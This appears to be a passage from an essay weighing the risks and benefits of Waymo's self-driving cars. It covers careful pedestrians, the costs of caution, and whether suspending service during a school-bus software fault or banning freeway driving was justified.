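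The objection is stronger when an unusually careful person makes it. These invented figures show the annual risk of injury per 100,000 people for two pedestrians.

| | Among human drivers | Among self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average pedestrian | 10 | 4 |
| Very careful pedestrian | 2 | 3 |

The self-driving cars make the average pedestrian much safer but the careful pedestrian less safe, because her habits protected her from human drivers' mistakes and are almost useless against the cars' mistakes. She could fairly complain that she is in more danger although she has done nothing wrong, much as Lawlor's careful pedestrian could if cars swerved onto the pavement.

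With Waymo's current figures, though, hardly anyone can be in her position. Its cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if being careful gave no protection against a Waymo, a pedestrian would be worse off only if her care already made her risk from human drivers more than 93% lower than average. Some people may be that careful, but most who think they are must be wrong.

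Guarding against danger also causes harms that crash rates don't measure. A parent who can't tell what the cars near a school will do may stop letting her daughter walk there, which keeps the girl safe from the cars but leaves her worse off. Road workers turn their backs to traffic because they rely on the cones to keep cars away, and they can't do their jobs while watching for every robotaxi. Companies can and should reduce this harm by telling people about faults as soon as they find them. Otherwise, this argument does more to explain people's unease than to justify keeping the cars off the road.

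### The price of caution

Caution can also lead to deaths, so the right amount depends on how people would travel without self-driving cars. In Austin, Waymo's cars drove about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 400,000 a week. By the company's figures, they have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If Waymo had suspended its service there and human drivers had covered the same distance, we would expect about one more injury crash a week. The real number would be somewhat lower, because nobody would need to replace the miles that robotaxis drive empty.

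Suspending the service only when school buses run would have done less harm. If a fifth of the miles fell in those hours, it would have caused about two extra injury crashes over the nine weeks that the fault lasted. If the cars passed a dozen buses in that time and each pass had a 1% chance of injuring a child, which is a guess, the suspension would have prevented 0.12 injuries. On these numbers, Waymo was right to keep driving while it fixed the software. But most injury crashes are minor, and a car that hits a child beside a school bus may well kill the child. Someone who thought one such crash was as bad as 20 ordinary injury crashes would have suspended the service.

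The freeway ban is easier to defend. Waymo has published no comparison showing that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, so California gave up no proven benefit by banning them there. The error had come back after a repair, it put a particular group of people at risk, and a single crash at freeway speed could kill several of them. Riders lose some time by taking slower roads, but there is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on those roads.
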